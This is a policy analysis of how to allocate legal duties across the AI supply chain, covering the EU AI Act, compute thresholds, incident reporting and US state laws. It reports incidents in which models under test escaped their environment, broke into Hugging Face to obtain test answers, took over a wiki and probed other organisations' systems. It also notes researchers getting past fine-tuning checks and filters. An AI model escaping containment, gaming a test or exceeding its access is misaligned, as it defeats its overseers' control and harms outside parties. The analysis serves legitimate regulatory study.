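*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI supply chains. Where several parties could each reduce a harm, any party that the rules don't expose to liability will tend to underinvest in preventing it. For instance, the employee who approves an AI system's last step may be liable while the designer of the component that caused the error is not. The book finds that no jurisdiction has yet deliberately allocated liability for failures at each layer of such systems. Colorado has made a start with a new law that, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), divides responsibility between developers and deployers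 in proportion to their fault when an automated system contributes to unlawful discrimination in a consequential decision.

A duty at one stage can also change what firms do at another. In the economic model of *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a "generalist" develops a general-purpose model and "domain specialists" then adapt it. If a regulator sets a weak safety minimum for the specialists alone, the generalist can spend less on safety because the specialists will have to meet the minimum anyway. The finished products can then be less safe than they would be with no rule. In the paper's worked example, a minimum for the generalist alone made products slightly safer in all three domains. These theoretical results do not establish that real laboratories behave this way, but they are a reason to be wary of placing a weak duty on product builders alone.

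The firm that a law makes liable does not always bear the cost. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes a case in which a liable model developer raises its access fees, and nobody's investment in safety changes.

### Regulating models or the companies that make them

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) makes the best-known argument for acting at the model stage. It focuses on frontier models, defined in the paper as highly capable general-purpose models that could threaten public safety, for example by helping a novice make a biological weapon.

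Anderljung and colleagues argue that such models are hard to regulate at the point of use because dangerous abilities can appear without warning. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as it grows, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words, have improved suddenly. Some abilities come to light only after release. Safeguards need constant repair because users keep looking for ways round them. A model can also reach criminals and hostile governments through open release, theft or imitation, and rules for hospitals, banks and power stations do not bind those users. They therefore want developers to assess a model's dangers, let outsiders examine it, base the release decision on the results and keep monitoring the model afterwards. They think governments will probably have to enforce this, perhaps through licences.

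To decide which models to cover, they suggested starting with those trained using a very large amount of computation, roughly 10^26 operations, but admitted that their definition was too imprecise for a statute. California legislators used the same figure in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

Computing power has since become a worse guide. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that it had been a good one because progress depended on scarce chips and energy, so regulators could see which companies were scaling up and roughly predict the results. Then in September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which performs better when it has more time to work on a question. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it would almost certainly have fallen below California's threshold.

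*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists ways to make an AI system more capable without improving the underlying model: giving it more computing power while it answers, building tools and other software around it, or combining it with restricted data or equipment. One technique for using extra computing power made a small Qwen model perform as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Once someone finds a good way to build software around a model, the method spreads freely. A developer's tests before release may therefore miss capabilities that customers, or a hostile state's hackers, will later get out of the model.

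One reply is that the model still limits what a system can do. The most impressive demonstrations used models at or near the frontier, including Google's Big Sleep, which found a previously unknown software vulnerability. Goemans and colleagues accept this and want to keep rules for models. But they worry that more people can do dangerous things as widely available models improve, even if the best results still require a frontier model. They expect model rules to remain useful, but less so relative to other interventions.

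Ball and Ramakrishnan would keep the duties with the same few firms but stop using the model to decide which firms are covered. For example, the rules could cover companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. They compare AI with banking, where a failure in a company's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, so American law regulates banks largely as institutions. Drugs rarely become more dangerous after they leave the factory, so regulators can approve them product by product.

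This approach covers dangers that rules about models miss. An AI company might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or use a powerful model internally in combination with weaker ones. The approach also avoids arguments about when an altered model counts as new. A company could report at regular intervals on whatever it is training, storing or running, and report major decisions in between.

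Companies might try to split their spending among subsidiaries, but courts and bank regulators have long experience of seeing through such arrangements, and the firms involved are few and conspicuous. The possibility that dangerous capabilities will spread to firms well below the threshold is harder for Ball and Ramakrishnan to answer, and they write that they "do not have any very good answer" for that case. They suggest hardening critical infrastructure, which brings them close to people who would rather not regulate frontier models at all. Goemans and colleagues add that rules for companies work poorly for open-weight models, may favour incumbents and can turn into form-filling. Lawfare reports that the US executive branch is considering an industry-run regulator that would bind all frontier developers, which raises a further worry about regulatory capture.

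Proposals to regulate models and proposals to regulate companies both place the duty on the model developer, so for choosing a stage, the dispute between them matters less than it first appears. The proposals differ over which developers to include and how much of their work to supervise.

### Regulating uses and strengthening defences

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, would put most of the effort outside model development. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) makes resilience the main response to catastrophic risk. They develop the argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They write that AI has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium that made nuclear non-proliferation possible. The methods are public knowledge, and freely available models are at most a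 few months behind the best closed ones. A government that tried to stop AI capabilities from spreading would soon have to license releases and restrict open weights, and a single breakthrough in cheap training could still defeat the effort.

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather make attacks harder to carry out, whatever tools the attacker uses. For biological weapons, this means screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. For cyberattacks, it means paying people to find flaws and helping schools, hospitals and power grids test their own systems. They point to fuzzers, programs that bombard software with inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have been better than humans at finding flaws for years, and anyone can download them, but defenders put them to good use. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the early internet was less comfortable, when 15-year-olds could take down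 leading shopping sites.

Koonin similarly argues, in a paper for the Hoover Institution, that a country can govern how people apply AI within its borders. But no country can limit on its own what capabilities exist, because dozens of nations are developing them.

Ritchie answers that defence is sometimes much harder than attack. Someone whose engineered virus fails can try again, but a delayed vaccine comes too late for many people. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that users cannot detect a tendency to deceive that a model acquired in training, and that a rule about use makes little sense when the user may be the victim. This is a strong objection to a law that covers only uses, but a weaker one to screening DNA orders, which works without anyone understanding the model.

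Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the slow adoption they expect in the economy gives no protection against misuse, because a criminal need not wait for an organisation to buy AI and reorganise its work. (The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes that adoption will be slow.) They also concede that resilience requires action from many more people than a rule for a few laboratories does, and they doubt that the US government is good at organising it. They accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run.

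The disagreement is therefore largely about how long a restriction lasts and what people do in the meantime. If open-weight models catch up within months, a rule for developers mostly gives defenders time, which is of little use unless they spend it on work such as patching hospital networks. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) asks governments both to require testing, disclosure and accountability from frontier developers and to invest in defences against biological and cyber attacks. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how governments regulate its industry, but the combination makes sense on either side's assumptions.

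Resilience is easy to confuse with duties on adopting organisations. A hospital that uses an AI system to read scans is an adopting organisation and may owe its patients duties. It may also be the target of an AI-assisted attack, and would need protection even if it used no AI. Kapoor and Narayanan's proposals mostly concern the hospital as a target, so they do little for a patient whose scan the system misread.

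### Dividing duties by control and foreseeability

A legislator can also give each organisation duties that it has the power to carry out, covering harms it could reasonably have foreseen. The laboratory would be responsible for how easily its model can be jailbroken, the software firm for how the tool treats career gaps, and the retailer for using a warehouse tool to pick managers. Ritchie compares this with road safety, where some rules require manufacturers to fit seatbelts and others govern how people drive.

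This fits joint care better than a search for a single cheapest avoider. The boundaries are hard to draw because, as Reed and colleagues observe, no single organisation controls the whole chain.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, make this harder. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) describe an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran a vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. Its performance in one office was a poor guide to how it would perform with different people in another. It is unclear whether the developer should have foreseen the loss or the newspaper should have supervised the machine more closely. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the gaps in what each organisation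 knows, and that requiring providers to disclose more will not fix such fragmented responsibility.

A foreseeability test can also discourage firms from looking for dangers, if it makes them liable only for those they know about. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise this problem with rules that apply only once a developer finds a dangerous property in its model. Ritchie notes that a warning from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models with their developers' consent, could expose a company to negligence claims. It is better to hold firms liable for the dangers that reasonable testing would have found, though somebody then has to decide what testing is reasonable.

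### A worked example: unfair rejections

An invented example shows how the tests combine. Suppose a hiring tool's unfair rejections cause 100 units of harm a year, and a regulator can require a check at any of the three stages. The result depends on the number of actors, *n*, and four other quantities. The check's effectiveness, *e*, is the share of the harm it removes where an actor carries it out. Compliance, *c*, is the share of actors that carry it out. Each complying actor spends *k*, and the regulator spends *f* supervising each actor, whether or not it complies.

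harm removed = 100 × e × c

cost = n × (c × k + f)

The laboratory's check is weak because the laboratory cannot see the vacancies. The software firms can test their tools on matched CVs. Employers have the most effective check, since they can reread applications and overrule the tool, but only a fifth of them do so at first. The last row assumes the regulator spends five times as much supervising each employer and raises compliance to 80%.

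| Who checks | n | e | c | k | f | Harm removed | Cost | Harm removed per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 2 | 5.0 |
| Software firms | 200 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 48 | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Employers, light supervision | 20,000 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 14 | 10 | 1.4 |
| Employers, close supervision | 20,000 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 56 | 42 | 1.3 |

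The software firms' check gives the best return whether employers are supervised lightly or closely. It also removes the most harm under light supervision, but the employers' check removes more under close supervision. In that case, a regulator that could choose only one stage, and cared only about the size of the reduction, would choose the employers. A regulator with a budget of about 10 would do best to cover the laboratory and the software firms.

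If the three checks work independently, each removes its share of what the others leave, so the harm that remains under light supervision is:

100 × (1 − 0.10) × (1 − 0.48) × (1 − 0.14) = 40.2

Close supervision of employers lowers the harm to 20.6 units. This reduction of 19.7 units costs an extra 32 units, so it is worthwhile only if preventing one unit of harm is worth more than about 1.6 units of cost. Someone has to decide how much preventing an unfair rejection is worth, because that value can't be calculated from a formula.

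It is generous to assume that the checks are independent, because all three might look for the same thing, such as a difference in scores between men and women, and miss the same unfair rejections. Under light supervision, 52 units would remain if the smaller checks caught only what the software firms had already caught, compared with 28 if no two checks overlapped.

The ranking by return is also sensitive to small changes in the estimates. If the laboratory's check removed 12% of the harm instead of 10%, the laboratory would rank above the software firms. The table also leaves out any benefit to other products built on the same model. The employers' low return is less sensitive, since even perfect compliance at no extra supervision cost would raise it only to about 1.7. The compliance figures matter most for the size of the reduction, and a legislator should replace these guesses with measured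 rates.

### When a criminal uses the model directly

The result changes if the harm comes from a fraudster who pays for access to a model and has it write convincing messages to pensioners. No software firm has built a product for this and no employer has adopted one, so duties on software firms and employers have an effectiveness, *e*, of zero. They remove none of the harm even with full compliance, and the regulator still has to pay for supervision.

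The laboratory can refuse the requests and close the account. Suppose this stops 40% of the fraud, again an invented figure. At its earlier cost of 2, the laboratory would remove 20 units of harm per unit of cost, far better than anything in the hiring example. But if half of the fraudsters it turns away move to another model that is just as useful, the total reduction falls from 40 units to 20.

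Partial compliance can be much less effective against deliberate misuse than against unintended harm. If 80% of software firms test their hiring tools, applicants get roughly 80% of the benefit, because employers do not go looking for an unfair tool. But fraudsters do look for a model that will help them, and may all switch to the sixth model developer if the other five block fraud. A rule for developers therefore has to cover nearly all the models that are good enough for the crime, and it can never cover an open-weight model that criminals have already downloaded.

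Beyond the developer, the remaining places to intervene are with the victims and the services fraudsters depend on. A bank that holds a suspicious transfer for a day can prevent some losses, whichever model wrote the message.

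## Placing duties on model developers

Some harms, such as fraud by someone who pays for direct access to a model, depend mainly on what the model can do. These harms are a reason to put legal duties on the firms that train models. The EU has had such duties since August 2025, and California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws. The EU's rules faced their first serious test in 2026, after models that OpenAI and Anthropic were evaluating got into other organisations' computers.

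### The duties in the AI Act

Every developer of a general-purpose model has four basic duties under the European Commission's *Article 53*. It must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. It must give product builders the information they need to use the model properly. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to honour rights holders' opt-outs. And it must publish a summary of the content it used for training.

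A developer that publishes its model's weights and architecture under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the two documentation duties, but must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

The basic duties mostly concern information, so the developer of a dangerous model could satisfy them by completing the paperwork. The safety duties cover only models with systemic risk, which is the risk, specific to the most capable models, of large-scale damage to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commission's examples include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

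The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the safety duties. The developer must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay", and protect the model and the machines it runs on against attack. Article 55 does not list approved tests or set a limit on acceptable risk.

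### What the compute thresholds capture

The EU AI Act classifies models partly by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This threshold is only indicative, so the rules may not apply to a model above it that can do only a narrow range of tasks, and they may cover a model below it that is versatile enough.

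The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has the capabilities that create systemic risk. The law firm Steptoe explains that the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific experts. According to Taylor Wessing, another law firm, the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can update the criteria as the technology changes.

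A common rule of thumb gives an idea of the models involved:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of text it processes in training. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2.5 trillion tokens takes about 1.05 × 10^23 operations, just enough for it to count as general-purpose. Training one with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24, just under the threshold for systemic risk. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would put it over the threshold, although the two versions would probably be about equally capable.

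The lower threshold covers many models. The Stack reported in 2025 that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above it and another 126 that might be.

A developer can estimate compute before training begins, when there is no model to test. Large training runs are also expensive, so few firms cross the upper threshold by accident. But training compute does not measure what a model gains from tools or from more time to work on an answer, as the disputes over OpenAI's o1 and Google's agents showed. It is also a poor guide to specialised models. A model that only designs proteins might be dangerous, yet it could fall far below 10^25 operations and outside the definition of a general-purpose model. Designation can bring a small general-purpose model into the stricter class, but only after someone notices what it can do.

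### How the Code of Practice turns duties into procedures

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice for the Commission in 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed. Meta is the most prominent developer that hasn't.

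Under the Code's safety chapter, a developer first writes a framework for deciding which risks are acceptable. For each model, it identifies possible systemic risks, tests for them and compares the results with the limits in its framework. If the risk is too high, it must add safeguards or hold the model back. It sends the AI Office a report on the model and continues to monitor it after release. Because each developer sets its own limits, two developers could follow the Code but accept different amounts of risk.

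The Code also gives deadlines for the Act's vague duty to report incidents "without undue delay":

| Harm the model is known or suspected to have caused | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

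The developer must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). A firm can't delay reporting because it doesn't yet know all the facts. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, explains that the firm should report what it knows and record what is missing.

Following the Code does not guarantee compliance with the law. The European Parliament notes that only a harmonised standard, an official European technical standard, creates a presumption of compliance. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models. Signing still has a practical advantage, because Christoph reports that the Commission has promised signatories more trust and told other developers to expect more requests for information.

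### The AI Office's powers

Before 2 August 2026, the AI Office could only seek developers' cooperation. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can order the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have another year to comply. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) advises them to document which of their models the rules already cover.

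The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission can also fine developers for giving misleading answers or refusing access. Before issuing an order, the Commission can hold a structured dialogue in which the developer offers commitments, and it can make these legally binding. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the procedural rules, which took effect on 10 August and cover matters such as access to models and a developer's right to respond to preliminary findings.

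Central enforcement avoids the uneven results of EU privacy law, which 27 national systems enforce. But the AI Office has only 140 staff, 40 of whom work on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández. Christoph cites a study by the policy organisation Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, the model-sharing company Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its production systems. The agent had carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the attack. On 21 July, OpenAI said the attack came from models it was testing, which had escaped their test environment, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

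OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when, The Next Web reports, the models attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. According to International Security Journal's *OpenAI and Hugging Face detail AI-driven security incident*, the two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, in a separate incident that summer, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

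Two earlier OpenAI incidents came to light in September. In the spring, OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki for two months, where they left about 18,000 posts and passed messages to one another. Independent security researchers said that OpenAI agents had also targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' other claims.

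The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they are less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", implies. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Cornelißen counts more than 30 recipients, mostly firms that were not already in informal talks with the AI Office. *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (Nemko Digital, 2026) reports that the Commission did not name the recipients, and that Henna Virkkunen, its head of technology policy, said it had left out some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them. OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore not have been among the first recipients.

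On 11 September, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. By then, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from both companies. The Commission's scientific panel held a special meeting that day on incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

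The Commission was investigating both laboratories, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that the AI Office found these insufficient. Virkkunen has said the office's requests cover security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

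### Whether the duties begin before release

The Act's duties start to apply to a model when its developer places it on the EU market, meaning makes it available there for the first time. OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model it had never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. If the duties begin at release, OpenAI had no duties under the Act for that model.

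Much of the Act's text supports this reading. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Article 2(8) also exempts testing before release from the Act. Constantin reports that lawyers have cited the research exemption in the current dispute. The Act still covers "testing in real world conditions", but it uses this phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, so the phrase would be hard to apply to a test that escaped the laboratory.

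In the Hugging Face case, the Commission may not need to settle the question. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was already available in Europe. OpenAI therefore had to secure that model and report serious incidents involving it, whatever the status of the unreleased one. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) also considers the incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. A laboratory that tested only an unreleased model could cause the same damage, and the Act's duties might not apply.

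Article 55 partly supports earlier duties, because it requires developers to address systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development". Such a duty would be odd if it began only after development ended. But "development" could also refer to dangers in a released model that originated in its training, and Article 55 applies only to models that already meet the Act's definition.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, finds a stronger argument in recital 97 of the Act's explanatory preamble. If a developer builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. Engineers usually use a model inside a system with tools, data and permissions, so a coding agent that a laboratory gives its staff could bring the underlying model under the Act months before the public can use it.

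The same recital makes an exception for a developer's own model if the developer uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A laboratory might rely on this for a model that sorts its invoices. It would have more difficulty with a model that helps build its next commercial one, though nobody has tested this in court.

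Pistillo's argument is more persuasive for models that employees use every day than for models under test. A laboratory that is still evaluating a system has arguably not put it into service. The Act also defines putting into service as use in the EU, and a test at an American company may involve no one in the EU. Pistillo treats the wider question of internal use as open, and legislators who want certainty would have to amend the Act.

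### Which incidents a developer must report

Even if the duty to report applies to a model, developers and regulators can disagree about which incidents are serious enough. OpenAI appears to have treated its three incidents differently:

| Incident | How it became public | Report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected it; OpenAI later identified its own models | Yes |
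| German-language wiki | Outside researchers found it; OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September | Accounts conflict |
| RubyGems | Outside researchers published an account on 11 September | None by 18 September |

On the wiki, The Next Web cites a Reuters report that Regnier confirmed receiving an incident report. Euractiv's later article, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, states that OpenAI did not report the incident. Regnier's confirmation is better evidence because it comes from a named official. He would not say when the report arrived, which determines whether OpenAI met the "undue delay" standard. Reuters had found that OpenAI's leaders knew about the incident weeks before they confirmed it publicly.

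The Code's reporting deadlines depend on the kind of harm. The Next Web observes that nobody stole anything in the wiki case and nobody has shown measurable damage, so no deadline clearly applied. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty to report narrowly, since the one incident it clearly reported is also the most serious.

A reporting threshold based on harm leaves much to the developer's judgement. In the RubyGems case, OpenAI described its agents' tasks as harmless, while the researchers believed the agents were looking for a way in. OpenAI has the fullest record of what its agents did. If it does not have to report an incident it considers harmless, the AI Office may never see the evidence it would need to disagree.

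A better rule would require developers to report whenever a model gets into an outside system without permission, whatever the damage. A regulator could then learn from a failure of control before anyone gets hurt. This would produce more reports, many of them trivial, so the law could allow a short notice for minor cases and demand a full investigation only for serious ones. In September, OpenAI introduced its own framework for reporting misalignment, its term for models taking unexpected actions, but because the framework is voluntary, the company decides what it covers.

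Developers also have to detect incidents before they can report them. The Next Web notes that outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, discovered what had happened on the wiki. If the deadline runs from the day a developer learns of an incident, a developer with poor monitoring gets more time than one with good monitoring. A regulator can correct this by requiring developers to monitor for incidents and penalising those that should have noticed one.

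### Models kept for internal use

Laboratories often use models internally before releasing them. Pistillo cites GPT-4, which OpenAI's staff had six months before the public did. The evaluator METR found in early 2026 that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

Pistillo explains that a laboratory can also keep a model for its own use throughout the model's lifetime, and may use its most capable models to design and train their successors. Researchers worry that capabilities could then grow very quickly and that people could lose the ability to understand, audit or control the results.

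A law that starts at release could constrain the most capable models least. It could also encourage a laboratory to keep a model in-house, avoiding the duties while still using the model to write code or train its successor. Keeping the model in-house would protect outsiders from misuse by customers, but not from the model escaping, someone stealing its weights, or faults it introduces into the next model.

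The Code deals with part of this problem. Pistillo notes that the Code treats the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, and that a developer's report on a model must cover how the developer has used that model to build, oversee or evaluate other models. The AI Office will receive this information only if the model is itself subject to the Act, and it may receive it after the developer has used the model internally for months.

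### How US state laws differ

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, depends less on whether a model has been released. It covers a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates together also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

| Question | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
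|---|---|---|
| What triggers the safety duties? | Placing a model with systemic risk on the EU market | Training a model above 10^26 operations; for the heaviest duties, revenue above $500 million as well |
| Does internal use count? | Disputed | Yes, for large developers |
| When are incident reports due? | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
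| Who checks the developer? | The AI Office can test models or appoint experts | The law requires no independent audit |

California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of their models (quoted in Pistillo). They must also send summaries of their assessments of this risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. A developer would have to assess even a model it decides never to release. However, the law's training-compute threshold is ten times that of the EU AI Act, so it misses some models that the Act covers after release.

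California's definition of a reportable incident is narrower than its rule on internal use. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer can also count, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might therefore not qualify, although the law covers the kind of company and model involved. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, which gives the state another source of evidence.

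New York's legislature amended the RAISE Act in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, and the act takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Illinois also adopted a law on frontier developers in 2026. A developer that operates nationally will probably have to follow the strictest state rule on each point, so one state's law can affect the models available in the others.

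The federal government has tried to override state rules. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked for a proposed national framework that would override conflicting state laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so a lasting override requires an act of Congress or a successful lawsuit.

### The case for and against this stage

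In its first months, the AI Office contacted more than 30 developers in a single round of requests, which supports the argument that a regulator can reach developers more easily than it can reach employers. This advantage is greatest for systemic risks, where correcting a model once can protect people whichever product they use.

The AI Office can order a model recalled, but this would disrupt every product that depends on the model. A regulator may hesitate to impose that disruption on hospitals and software firms that have done nothing wrong. Cornelißen advises product builders to prepare for a recall by making it easy to switch models. Withdrawal achieves nothing if the model was never released, so the regulator would instead need the power to order better containment or stop a test.

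The developer also supplies most of the evidence. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance notes that OpenAI, the company responsible for the Hugging Face incident, supplied nearly everything the public knows about it, although Hugging Face had detected the intrusion independently. The Act keeps the documents developers submit confidential, which protects trade secrets and security details but prevents outsiders from checking the regulator's conclusions. Mätzler says the AI Office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and product builders. The office can also test models itself, but testing a finished model will not show what an earlier version did in the laboratory, so investigators also need the logs.

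An invented example shows why independent evidence matters. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €20 billion considers hiding an incident. The maximum fine is €600 million, but the developer thinks there is only a 10% chance that outsiders will discover the incident, and a 20% chance that the Commission will then impose the full fine:

expected fine = €600 million × 0.10 × 0.20 = €12 million

If whistleblowers and outside researchers raised the chance of discovery to 50%, the expected fine would be €60 million. Without them, the Commission would have to increase the maximum fine fivefold to get the same effect.

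It would be better for a new law to apply from training or first internal use than from release. From that point, the developer would have to secure the model, test it in proportion to its abilities and preserve logs. Duties to inform product builders could begin once companies start building products with the model. This would add work for a small number of well-funded firms and for a regulator that is short of staff. It would also require an international agreement or action by the country where the developer operates, since the EU has little power over a company that trains a model abroad and never offers it to Europeans.

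## Using a developer's own controls on later stages

Developers restricted the use of their models before any law required it, and they can still act faster than a regulator. A developer can train its model to refuse certain requests, set terms for its customers and close the accounts of those who break them. These controls also apply to a fraudster who pays for direct access to a model.

### Whom each control binds

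| Control | Whom it binds | What the developer cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | Everyone who runs the model, until someone retrains it | Why a person is asking |
| Filters on requests and answers | Anyone who uses the model on the developer's servers | What people do with an answer that looked harmless |
| Usage policy | Customers who accept the contract | Use inside a customer's own systems, or by the customer's customers |
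| Identity checks | The account holder | Who is using a borrowed or stolen identity |
| Monitoring and account bans | The account holder | Work done offline or with another firm's model |
| Limits on fine-tuning | Product builders that fine-tune through the developer's interface | Tools and software that the builder adds around the model |
| Access for selected users only | Everyone the developer has not approved | What approved users do with the results |
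| Staged release | Everyone still waiting for access | How later and larger groups will use the model |

Training and filters can both produce a refusal. Training changes the model's weights, so the tendency to refuse stays with the model wherever it runs. A filter is separate software that checks requests and answers on the developer's servers, and the developer can update it in hours.

A usage policy is a contract, and it becomes harder to enforce further along the supply chain. Suppose the laboratory in the hiring example forbids customers from rejecting applicants unless a person has read their CVs. The software firm accepts this term, but the retailer has a contract only with the software firm. The laboratory could require the firm to pass the term on to its customers, but the laboratory would still see only CVs and scores, which look the same whether or not a recruiter reads the rejected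 applications.

Identity checks make bans harder to evade, since a banned user can otherwise open another account. A copy of Anthropic's help page in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* suggests that the company was introducing these checks for certain capabilities in spring 2026. The checks identify the software firm that holds the account, but not the recruiters who use its product.

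A developer can make customers upload their fine-tuning data to its servers, as Küspert, Moës and Dunlop (2023) explain in *The value chain of general-purpose AI*. The developer can then inspect the data and refuse the job, but inspection can fail. According to Williams and colleagues, the researchers who covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 got past both the check on their data and the filters on requests and answers.

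### What the misuse reports count

Anthropic publishes half-yearly counts of the accounts it bans. The figures below come from its reports of August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
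| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold in the last six months, but misuse may not have risen nearly as much, because one person can hold many accounts. The totals for the two later periods also include bans for breaching Anthropic's general terms of service or its rules on which countries it serves, so they could count a user in an unsupported country who only wanted help with homework. Anthropic does not break these totals down by reason.

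Better detection also raises the count. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic searched uploads for child abuse material by comparing them with known images. A year later, 2,018 of its 15,079 reports to the US clearinghouse for such material came from a classifier that recognises images nobody has catalogued. Those 2,018 reports don't necessarily mean that more people uploaded such images.

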